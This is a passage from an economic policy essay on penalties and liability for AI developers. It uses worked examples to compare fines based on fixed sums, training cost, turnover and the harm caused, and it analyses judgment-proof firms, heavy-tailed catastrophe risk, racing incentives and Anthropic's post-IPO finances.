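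A fine must exceed $2 billion to deter the example developer, and it must be $4 billion to match the extra expected harm. The table shows how smaller fines compare, using the same illustrative figures.

| Fine | Expected penalty | Result of skipping care |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California's and New York's present maximum for a first violation) | $250,000 | Gain of almost $500 million |
| $50 million (New York's original bill, first violation) | $12.5 million | Gain of $487.5 million |
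| $100 million (SB 1047, first violation) | $25 million | Gain of $475 million |
| $300 million (SB 1047, later violation) | $75 million | Gain of $425 million |
| $2 billion | $500 million | Neither gain nor loss |
| $4 billion | $1 billion | Loss of $500 million |

To reach $2 billion, a fine based on training cost would have to be 200% of the cost of this developer's model, instead of SB 1047's 10%. For a rival that matched the model six months later for $470 million, and gained as much by skipping care, the rate would have to be about 430%. No single percentage suits both companies, because the gain from negligence doesn't fall in proportion to the price of computation.

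These figures assume that the state fines the developer for skipping care, whether or not a disaster follows. Polinsky and Shavell compare this with penalizing only actual harm, in the example of a chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. Leaving detection aside, the state can charge the owner $1 million for using the tank or $10 million if it ruptures. The owner's expected cost is the same either way, but an owner with $5 million can pay only the smaller sum in full.

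The difference is very large when catastrophes are rare. Suppose the state charged the example developer only after a catastrophe, under strict liability. Skipping care would raise its yearly chance of paying by only 1 in 1,000, so the charge would have to exceed $500 billion to make the developer take care. That is ten times the developer's reachable assets, and it assumes the state always proves its case. The final text of SB 1047 came close to this approach because it included a harm condition.

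Fining the act rather than the harm is also difficult, because regulators must establish that a careful developer would have run a test before they can fine a developer for skipping it. A substandard tank is easier to penalize, since inspectors can see it and an engineer can estimate how often such tanks fail.

### When regulators misjudge the standard

The choice between the two targets depends on what regulators know. Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, distinguishes a price, which people pay for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which punishes them for doing something forbidden. A 1985 summary of the article in the journal *Regulation* gives strict liability as an example of a price and negligence as an example of a sanction. According to the summary, officials should use prices if they can measure the harm but don't know how people ought to behave, and sanctions if they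 know how people ought to behave but can't measure the harm.

People respond differently to prices and sanctions. If a price rises slightly, people who were close to changing their behaviour will change it. A sanction creates a sudden jump in cost at the line between legal and illegal conduct, and most people stay well on the legal side. Small changes in the size of the sanction have little effect, but moving the line affects almost everyone.

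A large fine can't make up for a weak standard. Suppose regulators require tests that remove only half of the extra risk in the example. The developer runs those tests and does nothing more, leaving $500 million a year of avoidable expected harm. Raising the fine from $2 billion to $20 billion wouldn't reduce that harm, because the developer is already obeying the law. The problem is worse in California and New York, where developers write their own safety frameworks and face fines for departing from them. A larger fine would make developers follow their frameworks more closely, but it would also give them a reason to promise less.

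An excessive standard can lead to the opposite mistake, too much care. Suppose regulators demand a further $1.5 billion of care that would prevent only $1 billion of expected harm. If the fine is above $6 billion, the developer complies and wastes $500 million. If the fine is $4 billion, which matches the harm, the expected penalty is $1 billion, and the developer would rather risk that than spend $1.5 billion. A fine matched to the harm therefore limits the waste from an overly strict rule.

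Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, give another reason for setting fines equal to the harm. If regulators try to fine offenders what they gained but slightly underestimate it, the offence is still profitable, however much harm it does. The article's example has a million people whose possible gains and harms range from $1 to $100. Ideally, only those whose gain exceeds the harm would act. When regulators misjudge both amounts by up to $1, gain-based fines lose 32% of the benefit society would get in the ideal case, while harm-based fines lose less than 1%. Even when the estimate of harm can be wrong by $25, harm-based fines lose only 4%, compared with 35% for gain-based fines.

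The same thing would happen if regulators estimated the example developer's gain at $400 million and fined it $1.6 billion. The expected penalty would be $400 million, so the developer would skip care and come out $100 million ahead. But harm is much harder to estimate for AI catastrophes than in the article's example. If regulators thought skipping care added a risk of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, a fine matched to the harm would be only $400 million, too small to deter. Polinsky and Shavell also suggest adding a safety margin to the estimated gain. That seems the better starting point here, because regulators could study a developer's budgets and release plans but have no record of past catastrophes. With a margin of 100%, an estimate of $400 million would produce a fine of $3.2 billion, well above the threshold.

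Under a negligence rule, a developer also doesn't pay for harm it causes despite taking proper care. Even when careful, the example developer creates $1 billion a year of expected harm, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 remains. Since it pays for none of this, it may train and release models whose expected harm exceeds their benefits. Under strict liability it would pay, and might decide against such models. Polinsky and Shavell consider this a fundamental advantage of strict liability, an advantage that grows with the harm that remains after proper care.

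### Does the multiplier have to be four?

If the detection probability is 25%, dividing the harm by it gives a penalty of four times the harm. Craswell argues in *Deterrence and Damages* (1999) that this multiplier is almost never strictly necessary. If developers can avoid all liability by meeting a clear standard, any sufficiently large penalty works. Otherwise, the right multiplier depends on how their behaviour affects the chance of punishment.

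Craswell starts with a factory that has a 1% risk of a toxic leak. Changing its equipment would cut the damage a leak causes from $6 million to $5 million, which saves society $10,000 on average. If the factory has a 25% chance of paying for a leak, the change saves it only $2,500 on average. Multiplying the damages it pays by four raises its saving to $10,000.

That calculation assumes the chance of paying stays at 25% whatever the factory does. In most legal systems, courts and regulators are more likely to punish serious violations. Suppose the example developer is strictly liable and has a 25% chance of paying if it is careless and a 10% chance if it is careful. If it could pay any amount, its expected liability without a multiplier would be $500 million when careless and $100 million when careful, so care would save it $400 million. A multiplier of 2.5 would raise the saving to $1 billion,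 the full social benefit of care. A multiplier of four would raise it to $1.6 billion, enough to make the developer spend too much on care.

This is a good argument for investigating carefully before raising fines, because a smaller penalty is enough if regulators can tell careful developers from careless ones. It doesn't justify a fine of $1 million, which would hardly affect even a developer that was certain to pay it.

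### The value of releasing first

The example developer's $500 million gain includes the value of an earlier release, and competition could make that value much larger. Suppose a few months' delay would let a rival take customers worth $2 billion in profit, raising the developer's total gain from skipping care to $2 billion. A fine would then have to exceed $8 billion to deter the developer. A fine matched to the harm would still be $4 billion, with an expected cost of $1 billion, so the developer would release early.

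In the standard theory, that is a good outcome because the gain exceeds the harm. But the developer's gain comes mostly at its rival's expense, and society gains little when customers switch companies. Polinsky and Shavell normally count an offender's gain as a benefit to society, but acknowledge that excluding some gains would call for higher penalties. In a race, then, a fine must cancel the advantage of going first, even if that makes it larger than the harm would justify.

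Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models an extreme case. Two players, which could be states or companies, are racing to release artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do all human cognitive work. The one that releases first pays a cost *I* and, if the system is safe, wins a prize *V*. If the system is unsafe, each player loses *D*. With *π* as the probability that the system is safe, and nothing for second place, the payoffs are:

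*going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*going second: −(1 − π)D*

The possible loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A player goes first whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

In an invented example, the prize is $100 billion, the cost is $10 billion, the chance of safety is 90% and each player would lose $2 trillion in a catastrophe. Going first has an expected value of minus $120 billion, and going second minus $200 billion. Both players therefore rush to release a system, even though each expects to end up worse off than if nobody released one. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", which widens as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

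A player that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it believes the chance of catastrophe is one percentage point lower with its own system, going first is worth an extra $20 billion in this example, so the players most afraid of a catastrophe might race the hardest.

Liability that falls only on the player who releases first doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that it must equal 2*D*, the combined loss of both players ($4 trillion in the example), to prevent release until the expected benefits to both outweigh the expected losses. The releasing player would have to put up the money beforehand, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond, and would get it back once the system had proved safe. Tan concedes that no company or state could provide such a sum for a global catastrophe, but shows that any smaller amount still raises the prize needed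 to make an early release worthwhile.

The sum could be far smaller under the rule in Tan's text, where a player forfeits the money for releasing a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the equations, the player loses it only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If forfeiture were certain, the required sum would be the expected loss, 2(1 − *π*)*D*. That is $400 billion in the example, and would be $4 billion if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000. As with the chemical tank, a charge for the dangerous act can be much smaller than a charge for the accident.

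The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the rival will release a system even if the other player waits, and that this system will be equally dangerous. If both could wait, the size of the catastrophe would matter. Tan cites a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that mutual restraint can last if the cost of a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the study models the choice before a race begins, when both sides can still hold back.

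The other assumption is that the winner takes everything, but in 2026 several AI companies sell competing models and others catch up within months. In Tan's model, if the second player received 40% of the prize, the prize would have to be five times as large before anyone rushed. The commercial race is therefore probably easier to slow than the race in Tan's model. A fine that applies to all competitors would help, because a developer loses fewer customers by waiting if its rivals must wait too. Exempting cheaper models, as SB 1047 would have done, weakens this effect by leaving some rivals free to go ahead.

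### Worse violations need larger fines

Some developers will break the rules whatever the fine, but the law should still give them a reason to choose the less dangerous violation. Economists call this marginal deterrence, a name that apparently comes from Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974). Polinsky and Shavell use the example of kidnappers, who have less reason to spare their victims if kidnapping carries as severe a penalty as murder.

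Suppose the example developer could take a shortcut that gains it $350 million and adds $300 million of expected harm, or skip all care, which still gains it $500 million and adds $1 billion. If the fine is $1.2 billion in either case, the expected penalty is $300 million. The developer then nets $50 million from the shortcut and $200 million from skipping all care, so it skips all care. If fines are instead proportional to the expected harm, the fine for the shortcut is still $1.2 billion, but the fine for skipping all care rises to $4 billion. The expected penalty for skipping all care is then $1 billion, twice the gain, so the developer takes only the shortcut.

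Under California's cap, a court that fines a developer the full $1 million for a serious violation can't impose a larger fine for one that is a thousand times as dangerous. Penalties for separate violations can add up, which reduces this problem slightly. The tiers that legislators removed in September 2025 allowed larger penalties for the most serious violations.

A steeper scale keeps fines for lesser violations low to leave room for larger ones, but developers may not take the low fines seriously. Regulators can avoid some of this problem by investigating dangerous violations more thoroughly, which raises the expected penalty without changing the fine. That works only if they can look for dangerous violations separately. If one audit uncovers both late reports and concealed risks, the fines have to differ.

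### Can a penalty deter too much?

One reasonable objection to multibillion-dollar fines is that developers receive only part of the benefit from their models. Suppose the example developer would earn $800 million a year from a model that benefits its users by another $2 billion. If it had to pay for the $1 billion of expected harm that remains after taking care, it wouldn't release the model, and society would lose a net $1.8 billion a year.

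A fine for negligence avoids this problem because a careful developer doesn't owe it. But as described earlier, developers may then also release models whose total benefits are less than the remaining harm. Legislators have to decide which problem worries them more. For catastrophic risks, where the remaining harm may be large, a modest charge on careful developers might be a reasonable compromise.

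Benefits to the public also affect how much care the law should require. If waiting costs the developer $500 million and its users $700 million, the full burden is $1.2 billion. That is more than the $1 billion of harm that waiting prevents, so by Hand's formula the developer should not wait. Tan argues that society can recover from a delay but not from ruin. Delays to most commercial uses are recoverable, but a delayed medical discovery comes too late for a patient who dies in the meantime. The best response is to look for precautions that take less time, such as testing during training, before concluding that safety isn't worth the delay.

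When standards are uncertain, even a careful developer may be fined. If the example developer had a 5% chance of paying a fine when careful, negligence would raise that chance by only 20 percentage points. The fine needed to deter negligence would rise from $2 billion to $2.5 billion, and a careful developer would face an expected loss of $125 million. Polinsky and Shavell note that companies in this position often take excessive precautions to avoid mistaken punishment, and that some may give up a useful activity.

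These mistakes do more harm when fines are higher, so clear rules become more valuable. Legislators could list tests that protect a developer from the largest fines, provided they keep the list up to date. They could also require stronger proof of negligence, but careless developers would then escape more often, and the fine would have to rise again to compensate.

Outrage at a developer's conduct is a poor guide to how large the penalty should be. Calandrillo (2012) warns that huge punitive awards for morally offensive conduct can deter too much and raise prices. Calandrillo also argues that courts should award punitive damages even without outrageous conduct if the defendant had previously escaped liability. By the same reasoning, a $2 billion fine may be right for a developer that skipped a test for ordinary commercial reasons.

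Developers might also withdraw from a state that requires costly care. Suppose one state provides $400 million of the example developer's yearly profit. If only that state required $500 million of care, the developer would lose less money by withdrawing. Residents would lose access to the model but still face the danger, because a pandemic or cyberattack could start elsewhere. Developers have less reason to leave when several large markets require the same care, since they pay for it once and would have to give up all of those markets to avoid it. If two such states adopted the same standard, leaving both would cost the developer $800 million and save it $500 million.

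## Why does liability for the harm fail when the harm exceeds what the firm can pay?

A penalty equal to the harm would not shrink as training gets cheaper, because a catastrophe does the same harm whether the model cost $1 billion or $50 million to train. But a developer can't pay more than it has. If the example developer causes a $1 trillion catastrophe, it loses its illustrative $50 billion of reachable assets, and the victims go uncompensated for the other $950 billion. It would lose the same amount in a $50 billion catastrophe, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay in full for the harm it may cause.

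### How limited assets weaken care

Summers (1983), in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how this limit affects a firm's decisions. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $30,000 treats an accident that would create $100,000 of liability the same as one that would create $30,000. In another, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, and might spend too little on making it safe, because the utility would never pay more than that.

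In the basic model, a firm that cares only about average outcomes picks the amount of care that minimises

*cost of care + chance of harm × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets*

Society would prefer the firm to minimise the same sum with the whole harm in the last term.

Suppose the firm has only one precaution to consider and the harm exceeds its assets. Under strict liability it loses everything after any accident, so the precaution helps it only by making an accident less likely. It takes care if

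*cost of care < fall in the chance of harm × assets*

Under a negligence rule, taking the precaution removes the firm's entire liability, so the firm takes it if

*cost of care < whole chance of harm when careless × assets*

Skipping care raises the example developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. With $50 billion to lose, it would spend up to $50 million on care under strict liability (0.001 × $50 billion) and up to $100 million under a negligence rule (0.002 × $50 billion). Since skipping care gains it $500 million, it skips care under both rules. Under negligence, it would take care only if it had more than $250 billion to lose, compared with the $500 billion calculated earlier for strict liability.

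Shavell also considers firms that can choose how much care to take, rather than only whether to take it. Under strict liability, a very poor firm takes no care, and care then rises gradually with assets. Under negligence, a firm behaves the same way until its assets reach a certain level, at which point it meets the full standard of care. For example, suppose that doubling the spending on care always halves the chance of an accident. A strictly liable firm that could pay 5% of the harm would then spend only 22% of the right amount, and its accidents would be about 4.5 times as likely as they should be. Under negligence, the firm would meet the full standard as soon as it could pay 25% of the harm.

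These calculations assume that the victims always win. If they won only 25% of the time, the example developer would spend at most $12.5 million on care under strict liability and $25 million under negligence. Strict liability would then fail however rich the developer was, because the developer would need to have $2 trillion at stake, and the victims' losses total only $1 trillion. Investigators would probably try much harder after a catastrophe than after an ordinary violation, so 25% may be too low.

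Having too little money and escaping detection have the same effect in the basic model. The example developer can pay a twentieth of the harm, so it behaves like a richer company with a one-in-twenty chance of having to pay in full. Multiplying damages makes up for a low chance of detection but not for too little money, because a company that has already lost everything can't pay more.

### Would care have prevented the accident?

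The negligence rule's advantage depends on how courts treat causation. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, point out that a careless firm may escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even if it had been careful. On average, this defence removes liability for the risk that would remain even with proper care. For the example developer that is half the risk, so under negligence it would spend at most $50 million on care and need $500 billion at stake, the same as under strict liability.

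The earlier *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) stated that negligence would keep its advantage even when questions of causation are considered. The later paper derives the opposite for care that only makes accidents less likely, and its algebra is simple enough to check by hand.

Victims might do even worse in practice, because American civil courts usually require them to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true. The example developer's carelessness exactly doubles the risk, so there is a 50% chance that care would have prevented a given catastrophe. Victims who had only these statistics would narrowly lose. They would have a better case if they could show that a test the developer skipped would have caught the fault that caused the catastrophe.

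Strict liability avoids this dispute. It also makes developers pay for the harm that remains after proper care, but limited assets weaken that advantage too. The example developer would expect to pay only $50 million of the $1 billion a year in remaining harm, so it could still profit from a model that does more harm than good.

### When a few disasters do most of the harm

So far we have assumed that every catastrophe causes $1 trillion of harm. Real ones would vary, and the firm could pay for the smaller ones in full. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest account for this by averaging what the firm would pay over accidents of every size, which is the whole harm if the firm can afford it and all the firm's assets if it can't.

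The result depends on how common the largest accidents are. Some kinds of loss have a heavy tail, meaning that most accidents are fairly small but a few are so large that they account for much of the total. A common way to describe such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which

*chance that an accident does more than h of harm = (m ÷ h)^α*

Here *m* is the smallest harm counted and *α* is the tail exponent. An accident ten times as large is a hundred times as rare if *α* is 2, but only about ten times as rare if *α* is close to 1, so a smaller *α* means a heavier tail.

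The average harm is *αm* ÷ (*α* − 1), as long as *α* is greater than 1. A firm with assets *t* pays on average *m* + *m* ÷ (*α* − 1) × [1 − (*m* ÷ *t*)^(*α* − 1)]. Dividing the second amount by the first gives the share of the expected harm that the firm would pay:

*share = 1 − (1 ÷ α) × (m ÷ t)^(α − 1)*

The table applies this formula to the example developer, with $50 billion of assets and a minimum harm of $1 billion. The exponents are illustrative.

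| Tail exponent | Average harm per accident | Accidents that exceed $50 billion | Share of expected harm the developer would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $3 billion | 1 in 354 | 91% |
| 1.2 | $6 billion | 1 in 109 | 62% |
| 1.1 | $11 billion | 1 in 74 | 39% |

At an exponent of 1.1, the developer could pay in full for 73 out of 74 accidents but would pay for well under half of the expected harm, because most of that harm comes from the one accident it couldn't afford.

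Suppose skipping care still adds $1 billion a year of expected harm, but through accidents that follow this pattern. Under strict liability, if victims always won, skipping care would cost the developer an average of $906 million a year at an exponent of 1.5, $619 million at 1.2 and $385 million at 1.1. The developer gains $500 million by skipping care, so it would take care at 1.5 and 1.2 but not at 1.1. When the same expected harm came from a single $1 trillion catastrophe, skipping care cost it only $50 million. Liability may therefore deter moderately large AI accidents well but hardly deter the worst ones.

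Nobody knows the exponent *α* for AI accidents. Statisticians can estimate such an exponent from the sizes of past accidents, with a standard error of roughly *α* divided by the square root of the number of accidents. Telling an exponent of 1.1 from one of 1.5 with reasonable confidence would take about 40 AI accidents that each did at least $1 billion of harm. Telling 1.1 from 1.2 would take about 500, and the law would probably change before that many had happened.

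Even a long record would not show whether the largest accidents follow the same pattern as the others, or whether harm has a ceiling. A software failure that costs $1 billion is weak evidence about an engineered pandemic, which would have different causes and spread differently. If no accident could do more than $100 trillion of harm, the share of the harm that the developer could pay at an exponent of 1.1 would rise from 39% to 54%. If there is no ceiling and the exponent is 1 or below, the average harm is infinite and the share that any company could pay falls to zero.

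### What kind of care does the firm take?

Spending on safety can reduce what victims are able to collect. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that a firm that might go bankrupt could therefore take too much care as well as too little. Suppose a firm has $10 million and a 50% chance of causing $10 million of harm. It can spend $2.5 million to cut that chance to 30%. This precaution costs society more than it saves, since it prevents only $2 million of expected harm. But it would also leave the firm with only $7.5 million to pay victims after an accident. The firm's expected costs, including the precaution, fall from $5 million to $4.75 million, so it buys the precaution, partly at the victims' expense.

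This effect is tiny when accidents are rare. If the example developer spends $500 million on care, it has $500 million less to lose in a catastrophe. But the chance of that catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000, so the expected saving is $500,000 a year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a study of insurance for AI developers, also concludes that the effect would do little to counter the judgment-proof problem for unlikely catastrophes.

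A more serious complication is that some precautions limit the damage instead of making an accident less likely. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest give the example of a ship, where better navigation equipment makes a wreck less likely and lifeboats reduce deaths if there is one. Under strict liability, an owner who expects to go bankrupt after any wreck has no financial reason to buy lifeboats, because they would not reduce what the owner pays. The owner might even spend too much on navigation, since wrecks without lifeboats cost the owner more.

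For an AI developer, testing a model before release is like the navigation equipment, and being able to shut the model down quickly is like the lifeboats. Suppose a shutdown system would reduce the harm from a catastrophe from $1 trillion to $200 billion. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2 in 1,000, the system would save society an average of $1.6 billion a year. It would save the example developer nothing, because the developer would lose its $50 billion either way. The developer would gain only if the system kept the harm below $50 billion.

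Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that a firm in this position takes either full care or none, and that a negligence rule works better here than strict liability. If the law required the shutdown system, and installing it freed the developer from liability, the developer would spend up to $100 million on it. The system is worth far more than that to everyone else, but under strict liability the developer would have no reason to install it.

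### Choosing to have little to lose

Firms can also choose how much of their wealth victims can reach. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes New York taxis in the 1990s. An owner's main asset was the medallion, a licence worth about $275,000. Many owners had borrowed so heavily against their medallions that people who were injured by their taxis and won in court could collect little. Owners of large fleets often split them into companies with two or three medallions each.

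In Che and Spier's example, a taxi owner has a $300 medallion, $200 in earnings and a one-in-ten chance of causing $1,000 of harm. If the owner borrows $300 and pledges the medallion, the lender takes it after an accident and the victim gets only the $200 in earnings. If the medallion were not pledged and the victim were paid before the lender, the victim would get $500.

Surprisingly, the pledge makes the owner more careful if the size of the loan is fixed. A lender who is sure of getting the medallion charges no interest in this example. A lender who ranks behind the victim would charge about 11%, leaving the owner with only $167 to lose in an accident instead of $200. If a precaution costs $18 and lowers the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%, it saves the owner an average of $20 with the pledge but only $16.70 without it, so the owner takes the precaution only with the pledge.

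But owners can go beyond $300 by also borrowing against the $200 of earnings. Once they spend the money, they have nothing left to lose. Che and Spier therefore suggest letting lenders rank ahead of victims only up to a fixed limit. Like the taxi owner, an AI developer could pledge its chips and future revenue to lenders and pay the borrowed cash to shareholders. It could also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

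SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act each had a clause against such subsidiaries. The New York clause, as first printed by the State Senate, required courts to disregard corporate boundaries and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had structured themselves partly to limit liability, purposely and unreasonably, and if that structure stood in the way of collecting penalties or damages or enforcing a court order.

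A clause like this would make a difference because courts may not hold a company's owner liable merely because the company has too little money. Che and Spier mention *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 case in which a taxi business had put each cab in its own company, and the court refused to hold the owner liable on that ground alone. But the New York clause covered only affiliated companies. An outside lender with a valid claim on the chips would still have been paid before the victims, and an independent start-up with few assets would have had no affiliates to hold liable.

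### What could developers pay in late 2026?

Anthropic offers the clearest view of a leading developer's finances because it published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and $11.5 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. In November it raised another $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Those holdings and the money raised total about $203 billion, before fees and anything it has spent since.

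The shares are worth far more. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the shares opened 34% higher the next day, briefly raising that value above $2 trillion.

| Item | Amount | Could a court collect it for victims? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, short-term investments and money from the share sale | About $203 billion | Yes, but other creditors would claim a share |
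| Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 | $11.5 billion | Only what remains after costs, and only if customers stay |
| Value of all shares at the offer price | $1.5 trillion | No, because the shares belong to investors; victims might take over the business at whatever it was then worth |
| Computing contracts that Anthropic can't cancel | About $441 billion | No, since these are obligations that compete with victims' claims |

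The contracts matter because victims usually have no priority over a company's ordinary creditors. Suppose a disaster did $100 billion of harm, Anthropic went bankrupt and its suppliers claimed the full $441 billion. If everyone shared the $203 billion in proportion to their claims, the victims would receive about $38 billion, although the cash alone could have covered their losses twice. That estimate is pessimistic, because suppliers could rent some of the computers to other customers and would claim less.

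Victims would find little equipment to sell. Tully notes that Anthropic rents most of its computing, so it spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-term assets in the first half of 2026. One equipment lease commits it to about $125 billion in rent over five years, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. Franzen explains that most of the $80.7 billion loss the prospectus reports for the half-year came from a rise in the accounting value of notes that investors could convert into shares. That rise didn't use up cash, and operations brought in $3.9 billion.

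If the example developer had $203 billion to lose instead of $50 billion, it would spend up to $203 million on care under strict liability and up to $406 million under negligence, both less than $500 million. According to Franzen, Anthropic warns investors that a severe AI incident could cause more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover.

There is a good argument that deterrence depends on how much the owners would lose, even if nobody collected it, rather than on how much cash the company could pay. A company that caused a catastrophe might lose its customers and its licence to operate, and its shares might become worthless whatever the courts did. A developer with $1.5 trillion to lose and facing the example's risks would spend up to $1.5 billion on care to cut the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. On this view, the most valuable developers already have enough at stake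 to take the $500 million precaution.

But the gain from negligence probably grows with the company. Strict liability deters negligence only if that gain, as a fraction of what the owners could lose, is smaller than the amount by which care lowers the chance of catastrophe, which is 0.1% in the example. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, 0.1% is $1.5 billion, or about 12 days of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter. Careful testing could easily cost more than that if it delayed an important model by several months. Share prices can also fall by half without any catastrophe, which would reduce the owners' incentive to take care.

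Other leading developers have large resources too. CBS News reports that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, and that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March. The developers behind them are much smaller. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue.

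This gap matters more as training gets cheaper. If a rival with $1 billion in assets matched the example developer's model, it could do the same $1 trillion of harm. Unless insurance or a shared fund put more money at stake, the rival would spend at most $1 million on care under strict liability and $2 million under negligence. Liability therefore weakens as smaller companies catch up, just as a fine tied to training cost does.

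### If no court survives

If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, so the developer's liability would be zero however large its assets and however clear its fault. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* that Anthropic's prospectus included a fear that AI could end humanity. If half of the example developer's risk were of extinction, the most it would spend on care because of liability would also halve, to $25 million under strict liability and $50 million under negligence.

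If a developer can pay at most $50 billion, human extinction reduces its liability from that amount to zero, because no one is left to sue. That drop is much smaller than the full value of what humanity would lose, but it still reverses one incentive. A precaution that turned human extinction into a $1 trillion disaster would be enormously valuable, yet it would raise the developer's liability from zero to $50 billion.

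Developers' owners and staff want to survive, which gives them a reason to be careful even without the courts. That reason is weaker in a race like the one Tan models, where they expect a rival to release something just as dangerous. The authorities can deter developers from risking such a catastrophe only with penalties they collect before it happens, either for the dangerous conduct itself or for smaller accidents.

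## Do fines based on turnover, profit or days of violation deter better?

A fine for skipping care must exceed $2 billion to deter the example developer. The table shows how close each penalty base comes to that amount, using the same illustrative figures and a 25% chance of detection.

| Penalty base | Maximum fine | Expected penalty | What it would take to reach $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum of $1 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 2,000 violations |
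| $250,000 a day, for a year | $91 million | $23 million | 22 years |
| 10% of training cost | $100 million | $25 million | 200% of training cost |
| 30% of training cost, for a later violation | $300 million | $75 million | 200% of training cost |
| 3% of worldwide turnover | $600 million | $150 million | 10% of turnover |
| The whole gain from negligence | $500 million | $125 million | Four times the gain |

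Every expected penalty falls short of the $500 million gain. The fine based on turnover comes closest, but at 3% it would deter this developer only if the chance of detection were above 83%. The ranking of the fines also depends on the company. For a developer with the same training cost but only $1 billion of turnover, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $30 million, less than a third of a fine of 10% of training cost.

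### Fixed sums and training cost

A fixed fine matters less as the developer grows. The example developer sells $1 million of services every 26 minutes, and would do so in about nine minutes if its turnover tripled. But cheaper training doesn't reduce the fine, and the developer can't reduce it by understating its turnover or profit. At 25% detection, a $1 million fine deters violations that gain less than $250,000. Publishing a document on time may well cost less than that, so the fine could work for the disclosure duties in California and New York. But a developer deciding whether to delay a release can treat the fine as a fee for going ahead.

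A fine based on training cost shrinks for developers that catch up later, and any developer can legally lower it, for example by choosing a low rental price for computing power or distilling another company's model. A rate of 200% would make the example developer break even. At that rate, a rival that matched its model two years later for $50 million would owe about $100 million, a twentieth of the fine needed to deter it if it gains as much from skipping care as the example developer does.

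### Turnover

Turnover measures a company's current sales. Auditors and tax authorities already check it, so it is harder to understate than training cost. Cheaper training doesn't directly reduce turnover, though competition could reduce it if prices fell faster than use grew.

With a 25% chance of detection, a fine of 3% of annual turnover has an expected cost of 0.75% of turnover. A developer profits from skipping care whenever it gains more than that. The example developer gains 2.5% of its turnover, so only a fine above 10% would deter it. Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo (2013) note in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* that EU competition law caps fines at 10% of worldwide turnover. With a fine at that cap, this developer would break even.

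Turnover is a poor basis for fining young companies, because investors value them mainly for the sales they expect later. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, so the AI Act's cap of 3% of turnover would limit a fine imposed in 2026 to about $138 million. That is less than 0.01% of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation in its share sale. If a safety shortcut raised the value of the shares by 0.1%, the owners would gain $1.5 billion.

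The date of the decision can also change the cap. Under a similar rule for online platforms, the European Commission uses turnover in the financial year before it imposes the fine. If it does the same under the AI Act, the cap on a fine for Anthropic in January 2027 would depend on 2026 sales, and sales in the second quarter alone would bring it to $345 million. Fast-growing companies therefore have a reason to want an early decision, and shrinking ones have a reason to delay it.

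Legislators could base the maximum fine on total spending instead of turnover for companies that spend more than they earn. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. A maximum fine of 3% of that spending would have risen from $13 million to about $1.2 billion. But spending on safety tests would also raise the maximum fine, unless the law excluded it.

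Developers that give away their models' weights may earn little from them directly. Epoch AI lists cloud computing and advertising among the ways China's leading AI companies profit indirectly. Suppose such a developer has €100 million in turnover. The AI Act's alternative cap of €15 million would apply, because 3% of turnover is only €3 million. The expected penalty would then be less than €4 million, however dangerous the model was.

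For large groups, the cap may be much higher than deterrence requires. Suppose another company has the same AI business as the example developer but belongs to a group with $400 billion in turnover. Its cap would be $12 billion instead of $600 million, although it would gain the same $500 million by skipping care. Bageri and colleagues, who study fines for price-fixing, see no good reason for this difference. They say it could discourage companies from entering new markets, though they doubt this happens often.

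Counting the whole group's turnover is still defensible. An AI model may help a group sell its other products, and those sales don't appear in the AI subsidiary's turnover. If only the subsidiary's turnover counted, groups could also lower their fines by placing their models in a subsidiary with few sales.

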